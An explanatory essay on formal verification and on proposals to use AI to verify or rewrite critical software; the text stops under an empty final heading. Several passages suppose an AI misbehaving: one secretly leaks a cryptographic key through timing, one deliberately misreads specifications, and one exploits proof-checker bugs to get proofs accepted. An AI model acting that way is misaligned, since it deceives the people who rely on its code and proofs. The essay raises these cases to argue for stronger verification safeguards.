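# Formal Specification and Verified Reimplementation as a Route to Safer Software, and What AI Adds

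## What formal specification and verified reimplementation are

A formal specification states, in a mathematical language, what a program must do or must never do. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the program meets its specification. The proof holds for every input the specification covers, including inputs nobody thought to try. Verified reimplementation means writing a new program to replace an existing one and proving that the new program meets a specification.

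Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, set out rules for such proofs. He expected them to be worth the effort eventually, but thought they would stay rare until much more powerful proof techniques arrived. They did, mostly because writing a proof by hand took so much expert labour. Since 2025 AI systems have taken over a good part of that labour, so people now propose verifying or replacing software that had always seemed too big or messy to verify.

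### What testing leaves open

Most programmers convince themselves that a program works by running it on examples. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) showed the limits of this approach using a simple circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible pairs of factors, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but its users need all of them to be right because nobody knows beforehand which ones will come up. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

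Taken literally, that is a little too strong. A function of one byte has 256 possible inputs, and someone who checks all 256 has in effect proved it correct. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that this exception appears in Dijkstra's own essay. But trying every input quickly becomes impractical as inputs get larger, since a network message of 100 bytes can take more than 10^240 values.

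Fuzzing is a form of testing in which a machine generates very many inputs and checks whether any of them makes the program fail. To fuzz a library, a tester usually writes a test harness, a small program that feeds the inputs to one entry point. Fuzzing finds many bugs with little effort, but *Kani*, a paper on a verification tool for the programming language Rust, points out that the inputs are still a finite sample. Even rare untried inputs matter for security, because a bug that one input in a million billion triggers would hardly ever show up if inputs were random, but an attacker who finds that input can send it on purpose.

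### Specification, program and proof

Verification involves a program, a specification and a proof. The program is the text that a compiler turns into a binary, the machine code a processor runs. The specification describes the results people want and usually leaves open how to get them. The proof is an argument that the program meets the specification. The program and the proof can be in different languages. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) describes the common arrangement in which engineers write the program in a language like C and reason about it in a separate logical language.

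The specification, the program and the proof can each go wrong in a different way. If the program has a bug that violates the specification, no valid proof exists. If the proof has a faulty step, a checker can catch it. But if the specification describes the wrong behavior, the program can satisfy it and the proof can be valid, yet the software still won't do what people want. The difference between the behavior a specification describes and the behavior people want is called the specification gap, and Fedorin stresses that proving the program correct does not narrow it.

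The standard notation for joining a program to its specification is the Hoare triple:

```
{P} C {Q}
```

In the triple {P} C {Q}, P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition. Hoare originally put the braces around the program instead. The triple means that if P is true before C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. A program that loops forever therefore satisfies every postcondition, so showing that the program ends requires a separate proof.

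### A worked example: copying n bytes

A routine might copy n bytes from one buffer, src, to another, dst, where a buffer is a fixed-length stretch of memory. The value of n might come from outside the program, such as from a form that a stranger fills in.

```
copy(dst, src, n):
    i := 0
    while i < n:
        dst[i] := src[i]
        i := i + 1
    return ok
```

Here is a reasonable specification, with len(b) for the length of buffer b:

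```
P:  0 ≤ n ≤ len(src), and src and dst do not overlap

Q:  either n ≤ len(dst), the routine returns ok,
    the first n bytes of dst are the first n bytes
    that src held at the start, and no other byte
    of memory outside the routine has changed;

    or n > len(dst), the routine returns error,
    and no memory outside it has changed
```

The routine looks fine and works on every name that fits. MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives an example that breaks this sort of code, with a 20-byte buffer and the 24-character name "Very_very_long_last_name". The precondition holds, with n = 24 and len(src) = 24. The first twenty passes fill dst with "Very_very_long_last_". The next four write "name" over whatever the program keeps in memory just after the buffer. C does not prevent this. The program may crash, and an attacker who chooses the extra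 bytes carefully can often make the machine run the attacker's own code. This is the classic buffer overflow, and GCVE's *CWE-120* page, from a public vulnerability database, lists 5,694 vulnerabilities under it.

Now try to prove the triple. The difficulty is the loop, because nobody knows in advance how many passes it will make. Hoare's way round this is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and that every pass preserves. If I is the invariant, B the loop condition and S the body, his rule reads:

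```
from    {I and B} S {I}
infer   {I} while B do S {I and not B}
```

For the copy routine, the invariant is that 0 ≤ i ≤ n, that the first i bytes of dst are the first i bytes src held at the start, and that nothing else has changed. The proof must also show that each access to a buffer stays inside it. Reading src[i] is safe because the loop condition gives i < n and the precondition gives n ≤ len(src), so i < len(src). Writing dst[i] requires i < len(dst), which can't be proved because the known facts, 0 ≤ i < n ≤ len(src), don't constrain len(dst). The values i = 20, n = 24, len(dst) = 20 satisfy those facts but make i < len(dst) false, so the proof attempt exposes the possible overflow without anyone having to think of testing a long surname.

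The repair is one line at the top of the routine:

```
    if n > len(dst): return error
```

After that line, either the routine has returned an error with memory untouched, which is the second half of Q, or n ≤ len(dst). In the second case, i < n ≤ len(dst), so the write is safe. The invariant is trivially true at i = 0 because no bytes have been copied yet. Each pass copies byte i and raises i by one, which preserves the invariant. The loop stops because n − i drops by one on each pass and cannot fall below zero. At that point i < n is false, so i = n, and replacing i with n in the invariant gives the first half of Q.

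The condition about overlap is easy to miss, but without it the proof could not show that writing to dst has not changed the part of src not yet copied. If dst began one byte after src, copying "abc" would produce "aaa".

A programmer can also put the length check in the precondition. F* is a language built for verification, and its example of a verified memcpy (C's standard copying routine) requires both buffers to be exactly as long as the number of elements to copy. The code then contains no length check, and each caller has to prove that its buffers fit. Our routine treats the source buffer the same way, since P requires n ≤ len(src). Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, came from code that violated this condition. A client could claim to have sent more bytes than it had, and the server copied that many, including private data beyond the end of the message. According to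 *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, an essay by a developer of the proof assistant Lean, the bug survived two years of code review.

### Who or what checks the proof

The proof above is in English, so a reader could miss a gap in it. A machine-checked proof includes enough detail for a small program, the proof checker, to confirm each step. Engineers use two main kinds of tool to verify programs by machine.

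An automated verifier takes code with annotations (preconditions, postconditions, loop invariants), translates both into logical formulas and uses a logic solver to try to prove them. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, both work this way. The solver can prove a step such as "i < n and n ≤ len(dst), so i < len(dst)" without help. It usually cannot find an argument by induction, so the programmer has to supply the loop invariant. When a proof fails, either the code contradicts the specification or the solver could not find a proof that exists, and according to the Dafny tutorial, it can be difficult to tell which.

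With a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, a person or an AI builds a proof step by step. In Lean, programs called tactics write out much of the detail, and a small core called the kernel checks the complete formal proof. A bug in a tactic can't make Lean accept an invalid proof, because the kernel rejects any faulty step the tactic produces. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts the C compiler CompCert among the early large successes of proof assistants, and the operating-system kernel seL4 is another. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* ranks proof assistants as the most powerful and trustworthy formal tools, but says even experts find the proofs slow and error-prone to write.

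An automated verifier saves much of this work but requires more trust, since a mistake in the solver or in the translation into formulas could let a false claim through. The developers of Verus do not plan to verify Verus itself. In his essay, the Lean developer also complains that proofs that rely on a solver often break when the solver changes. He has a stake in the comparison, but the problem would matter to anyone who must maintain a proof for years.

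The kernel of a proof assistant checks only the steps of a proof, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. The kernel rejects a professor's proof if it has a gap. If an AI system produces a thousand wrong proofs and one right one, the kernel can pick out the right one with almost no human attention. Code review doesn't work this way, because a reviewer can find a wrong program convincing.

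This holds only as far as the kernel is correct. The Lean (2026) release notes for 28 July describe a kernel bug that could let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, even a false one. The developers fixed it, and an independent checker did not have the same bug, though it had a different one. Lean's manual already classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones. For the riskiest cases, it prescribes writing the theorem in a trusted environment, building the proof in isolation, and checking that the theorem proved is the one asked for. The kernel is part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to mean what it seems to mean: the specification, the model of the machine, the checker, any unverified code and the hardware.

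### Three routes to safer software

Proving properties of existing code leaves the program in place, so users keep the software they know. Someone writes a specification after the fact and tries to prove that the source code or the binary meets it. If the code has a bug, the proof can't be completed, as happened with the copy routine, and a programmer fixes the code. The method needs proof tools for the programming language and a formal semantics, which is an exact mathematical account of what each expression in the language does. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* warns that old languages such as COBOL may have neither. Some language features also make proofs hard. Hoare listed pointers among them, which are variables that hold memory addresses and are very common in C programs.

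Translating a program into a memory-safe language requires less work than verified reimplementation, because nobody has to write a specification or a proof for the particular program. Memory safety is the guarantee that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. Languages such as Rust, Go and Java provide it through compiler rules and checks while the program runs. Viper's *Verifying programs with arrays* gives the example of a Go function that reads element i of a five-element array and a caller that asks for element −1. The compiler accepts the program, and a check on the index halts it when it runs. The verifier Gobra rejects the same function before it runs, and accepts it once the programmer adds the precondition 0 ≤ i < len(a). If the unchecked copy routine were translated into Go or Rust, it would halt at the twenty-first byte, so the attacker could no longer overwrite memory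 but could still crash the service. *Kani* lists such halts among the things Rust's guarantees don't cover, along with wrong answers and code marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for memory safety.

Developers write a verified replacement from the specification and use the old program mainly as evidence of what users expect. They can choose a language and structure that make the proof easier than one about old C code, but they need a specification of everything the program must do. One shortcut, which the Lean developer's essay recommends, is to write a slow program so simple that it is obviously right, treat it as the specification, and prove that a fast version always gives the same answers. If the old program did something useful that nobody wrote down, the replacement can meet its specification and still break systems that depend on that behavior.

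### Weak and strong properties

What "verified" means depends on what the specification requires. Memory safety is one of the weaker requirements. Freedom from crashes is somewhat stronger, since the halting Go program is memory-safe but still crashes. A copy routine that does nothing meets both requirements.

Stronger specifications state selected facts about what the program computes, but these facts are often weaker than they look. The Dafny tutorial has a method meant to return the absolute value of x, with the postcondition that the result is never negative. A method that always returns 0 satisfies this. The postcondition specifies the intended function only if it also requires the result to equal x or −x. A specification for copying an array can be too weak in the same way. In an exchange with Gerlach on the mailing list of Frama-C, a verification tool for C, a correspondent distinguished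 proving that two arrays are equal after the copy from proving that the target holds what the source held before. A routine that fills both arrays with zeros meets the first, weaker condition.

Full functional correctness means that the specification defines the right result for every permitted input, and the program always produces it. The copy routine's postcondition Q is a specification of this kind. It took a short paragraph to write for a five-line routine, and nobody has an equally complete specification for a web browser.

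Even full functional correctness does not guarantee secrecy. A Hoare triple describes the result of a single run, whereas secrecy depends on comparing runs. Two runs with the same public inputs and different secret keys should look the same to an outsider. The essay on Lean describes a hypothetical AI that rewrites an encryption library so that every output is correct but one branch depends on bits of the key. The program's running time then leaks the key bit by bit, and a specification that covers only inputs and outputs does not rule this out. The encryption scheme itself may also be insecure, even if the code implements it correctly. For that reason, *libshrincs* (2026), a cryptographic library in C, has a separate formalized proof about the security of its scheme, which followed the proof that the code meets its specification.

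## Proposals to use AI to verify or replace critical software

One of the earliest proposals to hand this work to AI is Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, a two-page paper that circulates as a Google document. It has no date and names no individual author, but Atlas probably wrote it in February 2024. It cites a news story of 31 January 2024, and an email of 28 February, *Atlas Computing updates* (Miyazono, 2024), listed a draft two-page paper for policymakers on the same subject. Evan Miyazono is the chief executive of Atlas, a nonprofit founded in October 2023 that at first had a staff of two.

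The paper is about the software in critical infrastructure, from power plants to pacemakers. Atlas Computing argued that formal verification would make this software much safer but had always been too expensive for all but the simplest or most critical parts. It wanted AI tools that would draft specifications from ordinary language, help people compare them and spot missing cases, write programs to meet them, and prove that the programs do. Verification could then become widespread "in years not decades". The paper gives no budget. When Atlas introduced itself publicly, it had raised nearly $1 million, mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Protocol Labs. Its later work has focused more on specifications. By September 2024 it had a longer report on the tools, which Lin (2024) outlined in the talk *Safety by Shared Synthesis*. Schmidt Sciences, which supports the project, says on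 its page *Evan Miyazono* that Atlas will build a tool for generating and checking specifications.

### Translating C into Rust

DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, chose a narrower goal. In July 2024, DARPA (2024) announced TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), hoping that large language models would make it possible to rewrite old code on an unprecedented scale. DARPA's *TRACTOR* page calls for Rust of the quality and style that a skilled programmer would write, without the memory-safety vulnerabilities of the C original. The programme combines language models with static analysis, which examines code without running it, and dynamic analysis, which observes code as it runs.

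Style matters because a program can be written in Rust and still be unsafe. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) gives the example of a tiny C program that greets the user by name. An older tool called c2rust translates it into more than thirty lines of Rust and marks the code that produces the greeting as unsafe.

Dan Wallach manages TRACTOR. Its six teams started in June 2025, some relying mainly on machine learning and others on programming-language theory. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reported a $5 million award to a team from four universities. A group at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the teams' tools. The first tests used small C programs written for testing, and Wallach thought it was too early to say which team was ahead.

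Wallach regards translation as the easier half of TRACTOR's job. The harder half is persuading teams to abandon their C code, which takes evidence that the new program behaves like the old one, and old code often has few tests and no specification apart from itself. People don't always want exact equivalence, either. In Wallach's example, a C program that checks a password first copies the user's input into an eight-byte buffer, so a long input can overwrite the variable that records success. Google's Gemini translated the program into Rust without this flaw, which a faithful translation would have kept.

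*The Great Refactor* (2025), by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry for the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has the most detailed budget of these proposals. It proposes using AI to move 100 million lines of open-source code, mainly C and C++, into Rust before 2030. The work would start with widely used libraries that have few maintainers and enough tests to check a translation against. Code that parses files or handles network traffic would be a high priority. A focused research organisation, which is a nonprofit with one technical goal and a limited life, would translate the code and then help maintainers and users switch. Bradley and Sastry don't expect the market to do this, because companies have reasons to secure their own code but not the volunteer-run libraries it depends on.

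Bradley and Sastry put the cost at $98 million over five years, including about $70 million for a staff of 43. They want $50–75 million from the government and much of the rest from technology companies. The total is roughly $1 a line. Wallach quotes an industry estimate of $1 trillion for rewriting a billion lines, or $1,000 a line, so the plan depends on AI making rewriting about a thousand times cheaper.

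The AI services account for only $5 million. Bradley and Sastry say that human review is now the bottleneck, and they budget for 15 Rust engineers to validate the translations. To read all the code, each engineer would have to get through more than 5,000 lines every working day for five years. That isn't feasible, so the plan depends on automated checks that the new libraries behave like the old ones. Bradley and Sastry admit that even extensive tests may not be enough to show this, though they think AI can do much of the checking.

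Bradley and Sastry expect the work to save about $2 billion. They assume that a vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix, that attackers exploit about 0.5% of vulnerabilities, and that each exploited one costs $4.8 million. The average cost per vulnerability is then $27,000, so saving $2 billion would require eliminating about 74,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities, or one in every 1,350 lines of code. They list no assumption about this density, although the estimate depends directly on it. The saving also requires people to install the new libraries, and Bradley and Sastry warn that operators of critical infrastructure often run outdated software.

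### Rebuilding software with proofs

Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, wants much stronger guarantees than memory safety. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026), he described how engineers and AI systems would first use Lean to verify existing code, then rebuild the most important software in Lean with proofs from the start. His targets are cryptography, core libraries, storage engines, parsers, network protocols, and compilers. For the database SQLite, which is in every smartphone, he would want proofs that a crash during a write can't corrupt the data and that a user reading the database never sees a half-finished change.

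De Moura's main reason is that AI systems now produce code faster than people can review it. He expects AI to make proofs easy enough to produce that they can make up for the missing review, and thinks this could cut the time needed to certify aircraft or medical software from years to weeks. He also wants the proof checker to be open source and independent of the company supplying the AI, since a company that sold both would be checking its own product. The essay has no budget or deadline. De Moura expects the rebuilt components to be free for anyone to use, and the work to spread across many teams.

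The essay *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time* goes further and treats code as disposable. On this view, a company's lasting asset is its specifications, and tools regenerate the code from them whenever something changes, much as programmers recompile a program today. If researchers discovered a new way for programs to leak secrets, a company would add a requirement and regenerate everything it runs. The essay predicts that within a few years, regenerating all of a company's code could cost about as much as a software subscription.

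The essay illustrates how good the specifications would have to be by imagining a government that gives every project to two contractors who are bitter rivals. One writes the specification, and the other may deliver any program that meets it, so the first has to assume that every sentence will be read in the least helpful way. A specification that still ensures an acceptable program under those conditions is safe to give to an untrusted AI system. This is a very high standard, and the essay does not show that anyone has met it for a large program.

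### Public and private money in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began to fund a test of these ideas in May 2026. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers £20 million in total. Three to six teams, typically of two to four people, would each get about £2.5–3.5 million to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties. In each eight-week cycle, a team would spend six weeks building and proving, an independent group would spend a week trying to break the result, and the team would spend the last week studying the attacks and choosing its next target. The teams must publish all their specifications and proofs. ARIA planned to start the first projects in September 2026 and end the programme in November 2027.

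One of ARIA's suggested targets concerns WireGuard, a widely used protocol for encrypted network connections. A team would build the software that decides which devices may connect to which others, and prove that only authorised devices can discover or reach a given machine, even after someone changes the rules or revokes a device's access. The proof would assume that the encrypted connection works correctly.

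ARIA expects each team to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average cycle, or about £1.3 million a year. That is more than Bradley and Sastry set aside for all the AI in The Great Refactor. The plans are nine months apart and cover different work, but the comparison suggests that ARIA doesn't expect proofs to be nearly free yet.

*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) explains why ARIA is funding proofs when the same AI could find bugs for people to patch. Nora Ammann, who directs the programme, also supports patching, but argues that better bug-finding helps attackers about as much as defenders, that defenders need time to install each fix, and that a patch fixes only one flaw. She hopes for an effort on the scale of the work that kept the Y2K date bug from causing a disaster.

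ARIA's programme began with the more ambitious idea of proving that AI systems themselves are safe. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argued for building advanced AI that provably meets human requirements. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described how this might work, using three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects on that world, and a verifier that proves the AI's actions meet the specification. A proof about a compression library requires only an exact account of what the program's instructions do, not a model of the world, so success with ordinary software is weak evidence that the larger plan would work. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said he likes formal verification but many papers promoting it for AI safety substantially over-claim. The case for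 verified software doesn't depend on who is right about AI safety proofs.

Companies are also trying to verify software with AI. In its *High Voltage* project, Galois is trying to prove, with AI's help, that WireGuard code already in use follows its protocol specification and is memory-safe. If the attempt fails, Galois will publish exactly where the tools fell short. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* covers a company whose founders include the verification researchers Clark Barrett and Ilya Sergey. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, reported $2.2 million in funding for a London company whose tool searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. These sums reflect investors' hopes and are little evidence of whether the method works.

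### The economic argument

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, a post of 8 December, gave the plainest version of the reasoning behind most of these proposals. Martin Kleppmann asks for no money and names no target code. He predicts that AI will bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering, because for most systems the bugs have so far cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them. As an inequality, verification is worth paying for when

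```
S + P < B
```

where S is the cost of writing the specification, P the cost of writing and maintaining the proof, and B the expected cost of the bugs that the proof would rule out. The argument then goes as follows:

1. P was the main cost. The kernel seL4, for example, needed at least 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of C.
2. AI makes P much smaller.
3. A proof checker can tell cheaply and reliably whether a proof is valid, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.
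4. B is growing, because AI helps attackers find bugs and because people are using more AI-written code that nobody has read carefully.

So verification should be worth its cost for far more software than before.

A proof checker can, by design, judge proofs from an untrusted author, unless the checker has a bug like the one Lean's developers fixed in July 2026. ARIA lists proof checkers among its targets because of that risk. The other steps in the argument are empirical. Project records can show how much of the cost went into proofs, but only tests on realistic software can show how far AI reduces that cost. Those tests must include the cost of the people who guide the AI as well as the cost of computing. Kleppmann wrote in December 2025 that a specialist still had to guide the process, and he extrapolated to full automation "in the next few years".

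As evidence that the cost of bugs is rising, ARIA cites cases such as Claude Opus 4.6 finding 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. This shows that bugs have become easier to find, but not quite that they have become more expensive, since the people who found these were trying to get them fixed. Whether the cost rises depends on who finds the bugs first and how quickly users install the fixes.

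The inequality also implies that even if proofs were free, verification wouldn't be worthwhile when the cost of the specification, S, is larger than B. Kleppmann expects specifications to become the hard part, but he thinks writing one is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. That claim is also empirical, and it is more plausible for a compression format with a published standard than for an old payroll system. He also points out that users, not developers, bear much of the cost of bugs, so a developer might skip verification even when it would be worthwhile for society. That is a reason for public funding no matter how good the AI is.

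Translation into Rust fits the argument less well. The compiler checks the memory safety of safe Rust with little effort, whoever wrote it, but nothing comparable checks that a new library does the same job as the old one. TRACTOR and The Great Refactor therefore have to rely on testing and expert review to check this, though a proof could show that it does if someone had a specification.

These proposals do not all support the argument independently. ARIA's call cites Kleppmann, de Moura and the later Atlas report as evidence that AI is changing how much effort proofs take, so a good part of the agreement comes from people reading each other's work.

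### Disagreements between the proposals

The proposals differ on whether to keep old code. Galois wants to verify existing WireGuard code, so its users would not have to migrate. De Moura would also start by verifying existing code, but as preparation for rebuilding it. ARIA funds new components and prefers ones that fit into existing systems without a redesign, such as a verified gateway in front of old equipment. Bradley and Sastry would replace whole libraries, and have set aside $10 million in grants for the maintainers who would have to work with the replacements. Verifying code in place may be safer than rewriting it when the code works but few people understand it, provided the old language has a formal semantics.

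The proposals also differ in how much they aim to prove. TRACTOR and The Great Refactor aim for memory safety. Wallach, like Bradley and Sastry, puts memory errors at around 70% of vulnerabilities in the C and C++ code discussed, so even this weak property would prevent a large share of them. But Wallach notes that a parser in a memory-safe language can still misread its input in ways that help an attacker. ARIA asks for proofs of selected security properties, and de Moura for proofs that components do what their specifications require. Bradley and Sastry see Rust as a step towards such proofs and budget for three verification experts, so the difference is partly about what to do first.

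Proponents also disagree about which kind of AI to use and which language to write specifications in. In 2024 Atlas wanted developers to move from general language models to systems built to produce verified output. *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time* likewise favours tools based on logic, and rejects English as a language for specifications. Its example is a vending machine that must dispense a product when a customer "inserts payment equal to the cost". Even if a template fixes the meaning of "when" and "shall", an AI system can still misread the words in between, by accident or on purpose. Kleppmann would let AI translate between English and formal specifications, and considers the risk of losing meaning in translation manageable. De Moura argues that general-purpose models are already good enough at proofs and that the tools around them are now the bottleneck.

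Bradley and Sastry apply similar reasoning to translation. They expect to need little basic research, because ordinary progress in AI should solve many of the remaining problems. DARPA, by contrast, is paying six teams to invent new techniques. Wallach asked in his keynote whether anyone still needs TRACTOR when language models are improving this fast, and he again pointed to the need for evidence of equivalence.

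## What a proof about a program establishes, and what it assumes

People who pay for a proof about a program get a conditional guarantee:

```
If    the machine behaves as the model of it describes,
      the proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and
      the stated assumptions hold,
then  every run that the model covers
      satisfies the specification.
```

A verified program can still fail if one of the proof's assumptions is false. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover chosen entry points and inputs under 64 MB, on a model of Linux running on RISC-V, an open processor design. A crash caused by a 65 MB file would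 therefore not invalidate any of the proofs.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions on which the kernel's proof depends. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of ARM assembly code are correct, and it leaves out about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. It also assumes that the hardware works, that the kernel manages the processor's caches properly, and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. Together with the specification and the proof checker, these items make up seL4's trusted computing base. Anyone deciding whether to trust the kernel can review this short list instead of many thousands of lines of code.

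### What a specification can leave out

Suppose the specification of a sorting routine requires only that the output be in order. A routine that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The usual repair is to require also that the output be a rearrangement of the input. For an input list xs and an output list ys:

```
in order:        whenever 0 ≤ i < j < len(ys), ys[i] ≤ ys[j]
rearrangement:   every value occurs as often in ys as in xs
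```

These conditions allow exactly one output for a list of whole numbers, but they may allow several for customer records sorted by surname, because two customers named Smith can appear in either order. If another program relies on the Smiths keeping their original order, the specification must require that too.

Nothing so far limits the running time. A routine could try every arrangement of the list until it found one in order. Twenty different items have about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements, so at a billion per second this could take 77 years. More realistically, simple versions of quicksort, a popular sorting method, are fast on most lists but take time proportional to the square of the length on some, and an attacker who supplies the list can choose one of those to tie up a server. The routine might also need more memory than the machine has. If the model treats memory as unlimited, the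 resulting crash can't happen in the model. The routine might also reveal the list, for example by leaving a copy where another program can read it.

A specification can cover all of this. It can limit the number of comparisons and the amount of memory. To prevent timing leaks, it can require the routine to compare the same positions in the same order for any two lists of the same length. Quicksort doesn't meet this requirement, but a sorting network can, because it compares a fixed series of positions whatever values they hold. But someone has to think of each requirement. The developers of seL4 warn that users may expect behaviour that none of the proved properties captures. Fedorin thinks a better programming language can't do much about this, since whether a specification suits its purpose usually depends on the world outside the software.

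A specification can also be adequate for one component while the system around it is insecure. In April 2026, the KelpDAO bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains, lost $292 million. Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, found that every audited component on the blockchain had behaved as specified. Attackers had compromised the operational systems around those components.

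### Vacuous proofs

A valid proof may establish nothing useful if its assumptions contradict each other, because any claim follows from a contradiction. Suppose that A is both true and false, and let X be any claim, such as "this program never crashes". Since A is true, "A or X" is true. Since A is also false, X must be true.

In practice the contradiction is usually less obvious. Suppose a precondition requires a list of 300 different byte values. There are only 256 possible bytes, so no such list exists. A Hoare triple only covers runs that start with the precondition true, so every program satisfies this one, including a program that erases the disk. If another verified routine calls this one, whoever verifies the caller will notice the problem, because they must prove the precondition and can't. But no verified code calls the outermost routine, so a contradiction in its assumptions about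 users or the machine can go unnoticed. A simple safeguard is to produce one concrete case in which all the assumptions are true.

Misleading definitions can make a proof just as empty. *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous Sonny, presents seven small Lean files that all build without an error. Five seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, one seems to prove that 1 is prime, and one contains no trick. Listing the axioms that each proof uses exposes two of the tricks. Another bypasses the kernel during the ordinary build, so only a separate recheck rejects it. The remaining three tricks pass every automated check, including one by a second proof checker, and a person can catch them only by reading the definitions. For instance, if a file gives "+" an unusual meaning, the checker can correctly confirm a statement that readers misunderstand.

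### Errors in the checker

Even a small checker can have bugs, as Lean's did in July 2026, and larger verification tools are harder to trust. *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool* (Regehr and Livinskii, 2021) describes the problem for Alive2, which compiler engineers use to prove that an optimisation is correct. False alarms are easy to find, because engineers can examine every error that Alive2 reports. To find missed alarms, testers need pairs of functions they already know to be different, and a good compiler rarely produces such pairs. Regehr and Livinskii therefore generated random functions, changed each one slightly, kept the pairs that gave different results, and checked whether Alive2 noticed the difference.

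The seL4 developers tell readers to worry about the proof's other assumptions before the proof checker. That is good advice when people write the proofs, because they rarely stumble on a bug in the checker and would have little reason to exploit one. It is less reassuring when an AI system tries thousands of proofs until the checker accepts one, since the accepted proof might depend on a bug.

### Proofs about source code and proofs about binaries

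A processor runs the binary, so a proof about source code helps users only if the compiler translates the code correctly. The formal semantics of the language must also match what the compiler implements. Because compilers have bugs, engineers can use one that has its own proof, such as CompCert, or prove the property about the binary directly. The table shows what people still have to trust if they use an ordinary compiler.

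| | Proof about source code | Proof about the binary |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | yes | yes |
| Proof checker | yes | yes |
| Semantics of the programming language | yes | no |
| Compiler and linker | yes | no |
| Model of the processor's instructions | no, but the compiler must get them right | yes |
| Model of the operating system | yes, if the program uses it | yes, if the program uses it |
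| Hardware | yes | yes |

Keles (2026) adds in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that proofs about binaries can use one processor model for programs in every language, whereas proofs about source code need a separate semantics for each language. A proof about a whole binary also has to cover any supporting code linked into it, which can contain bugs. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the code that supports a running Lean program.

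The disadvantage is that binaries are more complicated. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, compares two versions of a standard string-comparison routine. A simple version compiled for RISC-V has 14 instructions. The version that a common Linux library selected for Leip's x86 processor, the type in most PCs, has 316. A proof about one binary also does not cover others compiled from the same source. Anthropic's proofs are about RISC-V binaries, but as Anthropic acknowledges, most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM.

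Leip's work shows that a proof about a binary still depends on assumptions about the system that runs it. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 used Lean to model a program running under Linux on x86. Their proof assumes that the processor matches the one they used, that certain requests to Linux for memory never fail, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. If a server ran out of memory and one of those requests failed, the proof would not cover what happened next.

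### What the machine model omits

Most machine models describe the contents of memory and registers but not how long anything takes. Suppose a program compares a password with a guess one byte at a time and stops at the first difference. An attacker who can measure the time precisely can learn the first byte, then the second, and so on. For an eight-byte password, this takes at most 2,048 guesses instead of up to about 18 billion billion (256^8). A leak like this, through something other than the program's intended output, is called a side channel. Developers can prevent many timing leaks by proving that no branch or memory address depends on a secret.

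Spectre, an attack that researchers disclosed in January 2018, is harder to rule out. This code checks an index before using it:

```
if i < len(a):
    x := b[64 * a[i]]
```

To save time, a processor often guesses the result of such a check and continues before the check finishes. If i is too large, the processor may briefly read a secret byte beyond the end of a, and then load a part of b whose position depends on that byte. When the check fails, the processor discards x, but the loaded part of b stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can work out which part was loaded by timing later reads. In an ordinary machine model, the read beyond the end of a never happens, so a proof that every access stays inside its buffer is valid even though the secret can still leak. A proof that rules out Spectre needs a model that includes the processor's guesses. seL4's developers say that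 their hardware model does not include every channel and that their proof of confidentiality does not cover timing.

Concurrency causes a similar problem. The copy routine checks that n ≤ len(dst) and then starts its loop. If another thread, a part of the program that runs at the same time, raises n after the check, the overflow can return. The earlier proof does not cover this case because it assumes that nothing else is running. Two threads of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways, so tests will reach very few of them. A proof can cover them all, but only if the model includes the other thread. Leip's model covers only single-threaded programs.

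Hardware can also fail. If a cosmic ray changes a bit in memory, seL4's proof does not apply, though as its developers point out, traditional testing doesn't help either. On some machines, attackers can cause such errors by reading the same rows of memory over and over, which is called Rowhammer. Researchers have proved some cryptographic routines correct on models that include faults, but these proofs cover only the kinds of fault in the model.

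### Cryptographic assumptions

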